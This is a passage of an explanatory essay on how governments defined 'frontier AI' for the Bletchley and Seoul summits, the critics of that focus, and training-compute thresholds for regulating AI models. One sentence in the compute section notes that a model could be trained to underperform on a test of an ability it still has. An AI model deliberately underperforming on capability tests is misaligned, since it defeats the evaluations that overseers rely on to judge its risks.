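The Declaration also makes smaller changes to the UK's wording, replacing models that "can" perform a wide variety of tasks with models that "could". This may include models with abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated, perhaps because the models need further training or better tools. The Declaration also refers to general-purpose models "including foundation models", which, like the UK's "most often", implies that other kinds might qualify.

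Later in the text, the governments said that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and singled out systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". If that description fits some frontier systems better than others, then being at the frontier does not by itself make a system harmful.

The Declaration keeps the word "today's", which became awkward when New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. New Zealand was expressing concern about the previous autumn's models under the fixed reading, but under the moving reading it was concerned about models that did not exist when the other countries agreed the text. The difference had no legal effect, because the Declaration is a political statement in which governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" companies to be open about their plans.

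The UK did not adopt the wider meaning for its own use. Matt Clifford, who had been the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, repeated the definition from the introduction without mentioning narrow AI in *What does the future of AI look like?*, an interview from the following week. He wanted more scrutiny for companies whose systems might have dangerous capabilities, and said that "companies with a narrower focus should be free to innovate".

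### The same test under another name

In February 2024 the UK government replied to a public consultation on its plans for regulating AI. The reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), is a Command Paper, a document that ministers present to Parliament. It is therefore a statement of policy, unlike the discussion paper and the annex, but it is not law.

The new paper's glossary puts the definition in the past tense, with the words "For the AI Safety Summit, we defined frontier AI". It uses the shorter version, which omits "highly capable general-purpose". The government then explains that the paper will focus on developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI".

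The paper describes highly capable general-purpose AI as foundation models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models. This is mostly a new name for frontier AI. The only change from the summit's definition is that a model now has to be a foundation model, whereas the introduction's glossary included that only as a usual feature. The paper adds that such models generally range from novice to expert ability, and that some outperform humans at certain tasks.

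Narrow AI gets its own category, "highly capable narrow AI", for models that match or surpass the leading models in a narrow set of tasks, usually within one field such as biology. The Declaration had grouped narrow AI with general-purpose AI and left readers to infer that a narrow model is compared with others in its own speciality. The separate category makes this explicit. The government thought such models might need different rules, and that an existing regulator was more likely to be able to deal with them.

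However, the category is contradictory, because the paper calls these narrow systems foundation models, which its glossary defines as models that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The government may have meant models that were trained broadly and then specialised. Read strictly, the wording excludes a dangerous system built for a single purpose from the start.

The paper also contains the government's closest approach to a test. It proposed "dynamic thresholds" that would change as AI developed, and suggested basing the initial ones on a combination of training compute and measured capability. This again favours the moving reading, because such thresholds would not stay at the level of October 2023. But the paper gave no figures, and the government was still asking experts, "Which systems should we be targeting?", more than four months after it announced that it was working to locate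 the frontier.

Ministers did not want to rush a definition into law. They expected every country to need legislation eventually, but feared that rules made too early would miss the real risks or soon go out of date. They would consider a law only if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks and they doubted that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively. They also wanted to be confident that a law would reduce risk significantly without unduly discouraging innovation and competition.

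The same paper sets out the work of the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a new government body for testing models. Its focus was to be "the most advanced current AI capabilities and any future developments". The word "current" lets the Institute follow the frontier as it moves, without a fixed list of models. The Institute was not a regulator, and the government did not want it to certify any system as safe. Its three stated functions were testing, research and the exchange of information, and none of them included deciding which models were frontier AI.

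### The Seoul commitments

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies for the first time made promises that depended on an official definition of this kind. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu. Each undertook to publish a safety framework setting out the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below it. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or release the model. The commitments are voluntary, and the UK government classes the document as guidance.

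The text defines frontier AI almost as the UK had for Bletchley, but it covers "models or systems" and compares them with "the most advanced models" rather than "today's most advanced models".

Adding systems closes the gap that left AutoGPT outside the UK's definition. A company that attaches tools to a model must now consider what the combination can do. But the standard of comparison is still a model, and the text does not specify whether that model has tools. A system made of last year's model, a web browser and a good scaffold might match this year's best model without tools but fall well short of the same model with tools.

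This definition omits "today's", the word that best supported the fixed reading. The companies were making promises about models they would build over the following years, so "the most advanced models" most naturally means the most advanced at any given time. Someone could still argue that it means the most advanced models of May 2024, but the definition doesn't give that date.

The commitments apply only to frontier models and systems. Under the moving reading, taken literally, a company's promise to monitor a model therefore lapses once rivals have overtaken it. This is hard to reconcile with the companies' agreement, elsewhere in the text, to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", which implies that they would keep monitoring a model whatever its rank.

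The commitments don't specify who decides which models are frontier AI, so each company judges its own. They call for companies to take advice from their governments, where appropriate, on the thresholds for intolerable risk. These thresholds are separate from the definition of frontier AI, so a model can be frontier AI and remain below all of them. The company must assess such a model but need not hold it back.

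By December 2025, four more companies had joined, and twelve companies in total had published safety policies, according to an updated edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

The governments at Seoul used the term "frontier AI" in their own statements without defining it. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union recognised the particular responsibility of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI. They noted the companies' commitments, which define the term, but did not adopt that definition.

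The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), from a larger group of countries, is less consistent. It refers in one place to "current and frontier AI models or systems", as if frontier models were still to come, but the next paragraph discusses frontier models that are already "commercially or publicly available". The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to define which capabilities of frontier models could pose severe risks, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Such a list would help a government judge whether a frontier model was dangerous, but not decide which models were at the frontier.

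## Why the summit was limited to frontier AI, and who objected

The UK government's introduction to the summit included a diagram of what the event would cover, which sorted AI by how general it was and how much harm it could do. Rachel Coldicutt reproduced the diagram in her newsletter, *Just enough Internet*. It has four boxes:

| | Narrow AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| **More potential harm** | Narrow AI with dangerous capabilities: in scope | Frontier AI: in scope |
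| **Less potential harm** | Low-risk narrow systems: out of scope | Foundation models below the frontier: out of scope |

The two columns use different tests. Whether narrow AI was in scope depended on whether it was dangerous, so the drug-discovery system that proposed thousands of toxic molecules was included and a chess program was not. General models were in scope if they were among the best of their day, so GPT-4 was included without anyone having to show that it was dangerous.

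This leaves no box in the diagram for a general model that is dangerous but well behind the leaders. Such a model would belong beside frontier AI by potential harm but in the box below by capability. The diagram works only if the most capable general models are also the most harmful. The government did not argue for this assumption at length. It wrote that a "small set of potential harms" was most likely to arise at the frontier, or in a few cases through very specific narrow systems.

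Coldicutt thought the guidance was vague in some places and extremely specific in others. She pointed out that "dangerous capabilities" and "cutting-edge LLMs" (large language models) were not yet technical terms. The introduction's glossary defines neither, so a reader could not tell how dangerous a narrow system had to be before the summit would discuss it.

### The government's reasons

The government focused on two kinds of risk. The first was misuse, in which AI helps someone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, develop a dangerous technology or interfere with a critical system. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, a press release from the week before the summit, narrowed this to misuse by "non-state actors", which leaves out attacks by governments. The second was loss of control, in which an advanced system acts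 on its own against human intentions or values.

The UK government's main argument for concentrating on frontier AI was the speed of progress. It expected that companies might soon release models "many times more powerful" than those available in 2023. Even the developers might be unable to predict what such models could do, and people who wanted to cause harm would be able to use them.

The government also argued that other bodies were already dealing with misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation. It named the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Within the UK, it pointed to its March 2023 white paper on AI regulation. It did not want a short summit to duplicate this work.

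Bias still counted as a safety problem, because the introduction defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological and economic harm to individuals. A program that unfairly rejects job applicants causes harm of that kind. The government left such programs off the main agenda because it thought other forums suited them better.

That is a reasonable way to divide the work when a harm mostly stays within one country. National law can deal with an employer's biased hiring program, but no single country can deal with a model that people everywhere can download. The argument is less convincing for misinformation, which also crosses borders easily.

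### The Taskforce's new name

The government had already renamed its own AI team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, to match. It had announced £100 million for the team in April 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, describes the taskforce's first aims as largely economic. It was to give the UK "sovereign capabilities" in foundation models and encourage people to adopt safe and reliable ones.

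In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned against a race to build artificial general intelligence, to lead the Foundation Model Taskforce. In its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government gave the Taskforce the job of leading "vital AI safety research". On 7 September the Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce.

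Hogarth explained the new name in the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), the team's first progress report. He wrote that an AI system that approached human ability at writing software could make cyberattacks worse, and that one that became better at modelling biology could make biological threats worse. He argued that someone neutral had to test for these risks, or AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

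Taken strictly, the new name covers fewer models, and a narrower subject suited a small team. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department responsible for AI had one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience.

The definition that came with the Taskforce's new name was based on danger and differed from the one the government used for the summit. According to UKTN (2023), a technology news site, the Taskforce was to advise on highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". Brigitte Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI: Tracing the origin of a concept*, found nearly the same words in a July blog post by Anderljung and two colleagues.

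Eighteen days later, the government published its introduction to the summit, which defined frontier AI by its position relative to other AI systems and did not mention the earlier wording. Between the two publications, on 19 September, a minister used elements of both definitions in a written statement, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (UK Parliament, 2023). The summit would cover "the most powerful AI systems", while the Taskforce would examine systems that could pose significant risks to public safety.

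The change mattered because Anderljung and colleagues had judged that no model then in public use was dangerous enough to meet their definition. A summit using the Taskforce's wording might have had no existing models to discuss, whereas the wording chosen for the summit covered GPT-4 and its rivals.

### Did the summit set aside present harms?

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) announced it. The group, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO.

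The signatories called the summit a closed event, "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier AI. They gave examples of harm that AI was already doing, with algorithms getting people fired, lenders profiling applicants unfairly by identity or postcode, and police forces using discredited systems to predict crime. They argued that tackling these problems would also lay the foundations for managing future risks.

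The government could reply that the summit did discuss present harms. In a press release the previous week, it had promised sessions on election disruption, bias, crime and online safety, and listed societal harms among the subjects of its discussion paper. The clearest evidence is the government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries agreed with the chairs of the first day's eight roundtables.

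Four roundtables were about risks, and the other four were about what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. The risk sessions covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of frontier AI into society. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the session on society, whose topics included crime, elections and global inequality.

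Her group described the societal risks of known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The loss-of-control group, by contrast, concluded that current models did not present an existential risk, though there was not enough evidence to rule one out for future models. So not all participants who were asked about the risks of frontier AI focused on the distant future.

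The group on national policy also wanted governments to address existing as well as emerging risks, and the scientists wanted to better understand the risks of current models. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as risks at the frontier.

The summit did not ignore present harms, but the letter's complaint was mostly about balance, and the record supports that complaint. Only one of the four risk sessions was devoted to harms to society. Even that session was about frontier AI, while most of the letter's examples involve simpler systems. A program that scores loan applicants or predicts burglaries usually does one job and doesn't need a leading model. Even four sessions on the social effects of GPT-4 would not have covered the software that got someone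 fired.

It had left that software to other processes, and some of its critics had little faith in the British one, a white paper that relied on existing regulators and created no new powers over AI. In a debate quoted by Ritchie and colleagues, Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired a House of Lords committee on AI, predicted that the white paper would amount to "toothless exhortation".

The signatories also objected to the guest list. Kate Bell of the TUC said that unions and wider civil society had been "denied proper representation". The government had invited some civil society groups, and it held four official events beforehand so that more people could contribute. Its partners for these events were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, which represents technology companies. None of the four represents workers or people treated unfairly by an algorithm.

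Others organised their own events. The AI Fringe (2023) ran in London and elsewhere from 30 October to 3 November, and its stated aim was to widen the discussion beyond the safety of frontier AI.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that a narrow definition based mainly on extreme risks would in practice exclude all existing AI systems from international governance, although many were already causing significant harm. It accepted "frontier AI" as convenient shorthand for newer and more powerful systems but wanted a wide variety of systems to stay in scope.

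This criticism fits the Taskforce's definition of 7 September very well, because that definition depended on severe danger. It fits the summit's definition less well, because a model could qualify by being among the most capable, whatever its risks. But the summit still put the emphasis on extreme risk by choosing to focus on misuse and loss of control. GPT-4, for example, was in scope, but its more ordinary faults received less attention.

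*After the Summit* (2023), an assessment published by the University of Southampton, reports that many people in industry, universities and civil society rejected the summit's focus as "overly narrow". It also notes that the Bletchley Declaration acknowledged risks in daily life and welcomed other international efforts to examine them.

Few defenders of the summit denied that present harms were real, and the letter's signatories wanted future risks managed too. The two sides disagreed about whether attention to one came at the expense of the other. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics whom Nerlich quotes, thought that looking for risks that might never exist "distracts from the fundamental problems". The chair's summary instead describes work on the two as "not mutually exclusive".

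A whole government can work on both kinds of risk at once, but at a two-day meeting, time spent on bioweapons leaves less for policing. The government's case therefore depends on whether the other forums covered what the summit left out, which cannot be determined from the summit's own records.

*The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, defends the focus on different grounds. It argues that frontier AI differs in kind from other AI because even its developers don't fully understand how it reaches its decisions. Engineers write an ordinary program line by line, but they "grow" a neural network by running a learning algorithm over a huge amount of data, which produces a mass of numbers that nobody can read.

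This is a good reason to worry about neural networks in general, not just frontier AI. The face-recognition systems that police use are also neural networks and are hard to interpret for the same reason. The centre's examples show how hard it is to separate frontier AI from other AI. It counts the image generators DALL·E 3 and Midjourney as frontier AI, although the UK's discussion paper had excluded DALL·E 3 as narrow. The centre also uses a self-driving car to illustrate the dangers of frontier AI.

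### Dangerous models behind the frontier

Some people who accepted the focus on severe risks still thought it should not be limited to frontier AI. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* describes "frontier AI" as a very helpful term for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but adds that AI governance should not deal only with those models.

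The government's best reply is that the next leading models would be the first to have any new dangerous ability, so a summit with limited time could reasonably start there. The misuse roundtable gave this some support, finding that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it only "slightly easier" for less skilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons. Weaker general models presumably helped less.

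However, the reply would not hold for long. A model's dangerous ability is still useful to an attacker after the model is no longer among the most advanced, and by then anyone may be able to download a model with the same ability. The roundtable on unpredictable advances pointed out that nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released. The roundtable on developers also expected that societies might have to become more resilient to a world where capable AI is everywhere.

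In November 2023, leaving out models below the frontier therefore excluded little of the misuse risk from the summit. But the frontier would be a poor permanent boundary for safety rules, because as it advanced, the rules would stop covering a dangerous ability just as more people gained access to it.

The objection is even stronger for harms that don't require a very capable model, such as spam, fake reviews and biased decisions. For these, the number of people affected often matters more than how capable the model is compared with others.

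### The word "frontier"

Another group of critics objected to the name. The *Oxford English Dictionary*, which Nerlich consulted, defines the adjective "frontier" as "at the forefront or cutting edge" of research or technology, and as pioneering and innovative. A company that says it builds frontier AI is therefore praising itself, even in a document about the dangers of AI.

Gina Helfrich, in *The harms of terminology* (*AI and Ethics*, 2024), called for people to reject the term "frontier AI" altogether. Ritchie and colleagues cite her for the concern that the idea directs effort towards speculative risks to national security, so she objects to the policy as well as the word.

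*How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024) discusses the colonial associations of the word "frontier". It argues that in American history, the idea of land "up for grabs" gave people permission for imperialism and exploitation. Settlers treated land as empty when other people already lived there. The essay's concern is that companies will similarly treat AI as open territory that belongs to whoever arrives first.

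The term's history complicates this a little. The earliest uses of "frontier AI" that Nerlich found in a news database dated from 2018, and quite a few came from Chinese sources, with a fairly neutral meaning. In March 2018, for instance, *China Daily* reported that China's science minister wanted experts trained to tackle "frontier AI-related science issues". The term can still carry associations that its first users did not intend, particularly in English, where "the frontier" readily suggests the American West.

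Nerlich thought the word "frontier" might help attract attention because it could suggest both innovation and existential risk. Anderljung and colleagues had used it almost as a warning. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that adopted the term. The paper notes Helfrich's criticism but still uses the definition from the Seoul summit.

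Dropping the name "frontier AI" would be easy, and the UK came close in February 2024, when it wrote about "highly capable general-purpose AI" instead. A different name might be less flattering to developers, but it would not bring a loan-scoring program into scope or a company's older models under control.

### Whose category was it?

Jack Stilgoe, a researcher on responsible innovation who took part in the summit, accused the government of having "let the AI industry set the agenda". In a post that Nerlich reproduces, he also wrote that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI".

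OpenAI did not coin the phrase, which was already in use in 2018. But those early uses referred loosely to advanced research, and the definitions that shaped British policy came later. Although Stilgoe was wrong about the phrase's origin, that does not refute his claim about influence.

There is good evidence that AI companies had influence. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak in May 2023 and argued that the UK could lead an international summit on governing AI. He announced one the following month. Company researchers also helped to write the July paper that defined frontier AI by danger, though they were a minority of its authors. The government acknowledged drawing on companies' definitions for its own.

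Some of these ideas came from outside the companies. A House of Lords committee proposed a global summit in London as early as 2018, although it had the ethical use of AI in mind. Ritchie and colleagues are not neutral on this question, because one of them, Anderljung, led the July paper, but they report the criticism that regulating frontier AI would centralise power.

The frontier AI category could benefit companies by making them look important enough for world leaders to consult and by shifting attention from complaints about current products to future models. If the rules that followed were expensive, they could also keep smaller rivals out. Peta Masters, in King’s College London's *King’s researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), worried that leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists.

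However, the frontier AI category also singles out the companies that develop it for scrutiny. None of the eight roundtable chairs came from an AI developer. The scientists' roundtable wanted the burden of proving safety to stay with the companies that sell AI, and warned against repeating the concentration of power seen with the internet. Some participants suggested that governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe.

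The companies accepted nothing so strict. Sunak had said before the summit that the UK's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and everything the companies agreed to at Bletchley was voluntary. They clearly helped bring about the summit and supply its vocabulary, but the record does not show that they avoided any duty the government had been planning to impose. Whether the "frontier AI" category suits them depends on the duties governments attach to it, and in 2023 these were light.

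### What the definition changed in practice

Before the summit, the government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, as *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK’s Plans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes. Seven did so on 27 October: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government published its own guide to good practice, *Emerging Processes for AI Safety*, the same day.

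At the summit, participants in the roundtable on developers saw significant progress in these policies but wanted them to develop further "in months, not years". They also thought that the policies could not replace government standards and regulation.

The second effect was an agreement on testing, reached on 2 November. The UK government's statement of the outcome lists ten countries, including the US, Japan, France and the UK, together with the European Union. The companies were the seven that had published policies, plus Mistral AI and xAI. China had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration the day before but is not on the list.

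The participants agreed to work together to test the next generation of models before and after release. Governments would build up their own ability to test, share results where it was safe, and work towards common methods and standards. The companies agreed to support independent testing of the next versions of their models.

The tests were to cover "critical national security, safety and societal risks". This is wider than the two risks chosen for the summit, and it partly answers the civil society letter, since tests for societal harm could include bias. But the tests were for new leading models, so they would not cover the hiring and policing systems mentioned in the letter.

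The agreement also avoided most of the difficulties in the definition, because the government had in effect identified frontier AI by listing its developers. The participants agreed to test whatever these companies built next, so nobody had to decide whether an existing model matched the most advanced ones.

The third effect was a permanent institution, the AI Safety Institute, which the UK formed from the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first task was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024. The government dropped "frontier" from the name and gave the institute a wider range of risks to study, from bias and misinformation to loss of control. According to Ritchie and colleagues, its £100 million was far more than its American counterpart received. They also quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that his company gave the institute access to its model for testing.

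In the same week, President Biden signed an executive order that required American developers to report on their most powerful models. The Bletchley agreement contained no such requirement. It left governments to act "depending on their circumstances" and did not set out what should happen if a model failed a test.

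## Training compute as the test

Biden's executive order, which his successor rescinded, identified the most powerful models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25. Developers can calculate whether a model will cross such a threshold before they build it, but until the model is finished they can only guess whether it will meet a definition based on rank or danger.

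### How to estimate it

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate of the compute needed to train one is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At six operations per parameter for each token, that corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

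Many newer models run only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula uses this smaller number, the *active* parameters. The French company Mistral gives a figure of 49 billion active parameters for its Large 4 model of October 2026. Six times 49 billion is 2.94 × 10^11 operations per token. A model of this size would reach the EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP at about 34 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Llama 3.1-405B was trained on, and the American figure of 10^26 at about 340 trillion, about 22 times as many.

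The formula covers only *pre-training*, the long first stage in which the model learns from an enormous amount of data. It leaves out later steps, such as fine-tuning or rewarding the model for good answers (reinforcement learning).

A second method estimates training compute from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 chips running for a week. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the estimate must also account for how much of the time they were computing.

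Training compute is easy for a developer to calculate but often hard for anyone else, because companies often publish neither the size of a model nor the hardware they used. In such cases Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose compute it knows, then reads off the compute that would explain a new model's scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. By mid-2025 it had found 33 models that it believed had passed 10^25 FLOP. It rated only nine of these estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative, and it could not confidently place another 22 models on either side of that threshold.

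### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argue that training compute is currently the best measure for finding general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. More compute generally lowers a model's *loss*, the error in its predictions. Models with a lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, partly because more people rely on them. None of these links is perfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

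They still prefer training compute for practical reasons. A leading training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips, so companies plan it carefully and know roughly how much compute it will take. A regulator can therefore require precautions from the start, such as protection against theft of the weights. Compute is also hard to fake. A company could train a model to do badly on a test of an ability it still has, but cutting the compute while changing nothing else produces a worse model.

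Outsiders can also check the training compute figure, at least in principle. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or model design. This works less well when the developer owns the data centre.

Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more, so a high threshold excludes small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 FLOP about $70 million, assuming an optimistically low price for renting chips and not counting staff or earlier experiments.

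Under this proposal, compute would serve only as a first filter. The proposal compares the compute threshold to one in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. A platform of that size isn't necessarily harmful, but its size is a good reason to check. Similarly, a developer whose model passed the compute threshold would notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The results, including tests of capability, would then determine which safeguards the model needed. Some precautions could begin at the compute threshold, provided that the company could drop them if the model proved harmless. Most AI law would not depend on compute.

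If a compute threshold catches a large model that is harmless, the only result is some unnecessary testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because nobody is obliged to test a model below the threshold. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and they would leave such tools partly to other laws.

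Training compute also doesn't measure how general a model is. Epoch AI lists three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, among the models that probably passed 10^25 FLOP. A legislature that wants to cover only general-purpose models has to add that requirement separately.

### Hooker's critique

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She doubted that compute was a good guide to risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. She also objected that governments had not justified their chosen numbers with evidence. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper raised some relevant problems but misdescribed the existing rules and overlooked the limited role a threshold can play.

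Their reply reasonably defends the role they give compute thresholds, but it does not justify the specific numbers. They admit that nobody knows how much risk comes with a given amount of compute, and they present the choice of threshold largely as a choice of how cautious to be. In mid-2024, they placed the leading models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would cover only models trained with more compute than any that existed, which were the most likely to have new dangerous abilities. A threshold of 10^25 would include the current leaders, and one of 10^24 would add a wide safety margin but burden many harmless models. These thresholds were set relative to the models of 2024, and a fixed threshold does not move as models change.

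### Better algorithms

As algorithms improve, models with a given ability need less training compute and fall below a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler call this natural progress rather than evasion, and expect it to gradually weaken the link between compute and risk. They are right that developers need not be trying to avoid the rules, but the regulator still misses the models.

How quickly a threshold goes out of date depends on how fast the compute needed for the same abilities falls. That rate is uncertain: few researchers have measured it, and their estimates depend on how they measure performance. If the compute needed halves each year, the rate the UK government cited in 2023, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 3 × 10^24 after five years to keep covering the same abilities. If it falls to a third each year, the threshold would have to fall to about 4 × 10^23.

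Efficiency also differs between developers at any one time. When Epoch AI checked its method of estimating training compute from test scores, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the EU's threshold. The model had actually been trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it. DeepSeek-v2, another Chinese model, scored as if its developer had used 4.6 times as much compute as it did. Differences of this size can determine which side of the threshold a model falls on, though they matter little for models far from it.

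Heim and Koessler see arguments for moving the threshold in both directions. If regulators want to keep covering a fixed level of ability, it should fall as algorithms improve. It could rise if experience shows that the covered models are safe, or if society becomes better at defending itself. A lower threshold would bring in many organisations that can't easily afford to comply, because better algorithms also let universities and start-ups train equally capable models.

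Another option is *effective compute*, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. If a new method makes training four times as efficient, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 4 × 10^25. But the adjustment depends on which performance measure is chosen, and nobody can calculate it reliably until the model is trained. It may also force a company to reveal how good its methods are. Heim and Koessler therefore think effective compute suits companies' internal use but advise regulators against it for now.

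### Distillation and borrowed compute

A developer can also save compute by using an already trained model. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects to compute thresholds partly for this reason. Its August 2026 commentary, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists techniques such as distillation, pruning (removing the less useful parts of a large model) and quantisation (storing its parameters less precisely). These produce smaller models that keep much of the original's ability at a fraction of the cost. The commentary doesn't measure how much ability survives, so it shows that training compute can understate a model's ability, but not by how much.

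Adding the larger model's compute to the smaller one's could close the gap, but it is hard to say how much to add. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 10^26 FLOP. The teacher has 200 billion active parameters and generates a trillion tokens of training text for a student model, whose own training takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the text takes only the prediction step, at about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^23 FLOP in total. Counting the student's own training and the text generation gives 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Counting the teacher's training as well gives just over 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both. Under this second method, every other student of the same teacher would also pass both thresholds, however small it was.

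The EU's AI Act mentions generating synthetic data among the activities that count, which points towards the lower total. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the same question and leaves it open. The answer matters in practice because outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer used a larger model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI could rely on a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that training had not involved a larger or more expensive model.

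### Reasoning models and GPT-5

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. The most they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Scaling laws were also based on pre-training compute. And many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so measuring each version would be a lot of work for little benefit.

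The first of these reasons soon weakened. Around September 2024, developers learned to make much better use of compute after pre-training to train *reasoning models*, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute by a factor of ten without losing performance. In its illustration, the cost of pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million, while improving the model afterwards still costs $2 million. The saving varies between tests, and the estimate rests on limited data.

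GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Yet Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern.

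Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI was short of time. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more good training material, and competitors were already ahead in coding, so OpenAI improved a smaller model as far as it could. Developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. Thresholds based on the final training run leave out those experiments, even though OpenAI used them to work out how to improve the smaller model.

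Without OpenAI's records, the public evidence doesn't settle whether training GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25, a low-precision estimate based on test scores. If that is right, GPT-5 was below the American figure too, despite being one of the best models in the world. But at Heim and Koessler's optimistic price for compute, the $200 million in the illustration would buy nearly 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

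Heim and Koessler had partly allowed for this. They knew that improvements after pre-training could help a model as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute, and suggested that a regulator might set its threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. A tenfold saving is within their range but would use up all of that margin. They also thought that such improvements were unlikely to let a model overtake others pre-trained with vastly more compute, because some of the techniques work better on larger models.

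A rule that counts only pre-training compute makes sense only if the later stages of training stay small. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for those stages grows tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training after eight months, and the rule would miss half the total. Epoch AI expected growth at that rate to end within little more than a year, because the later stages would by then use most of the budget. In September 2025 it predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. A return to larger training runs would make compute a better guide to which models lead, but smaller developers could still use the new methods below the threshold.

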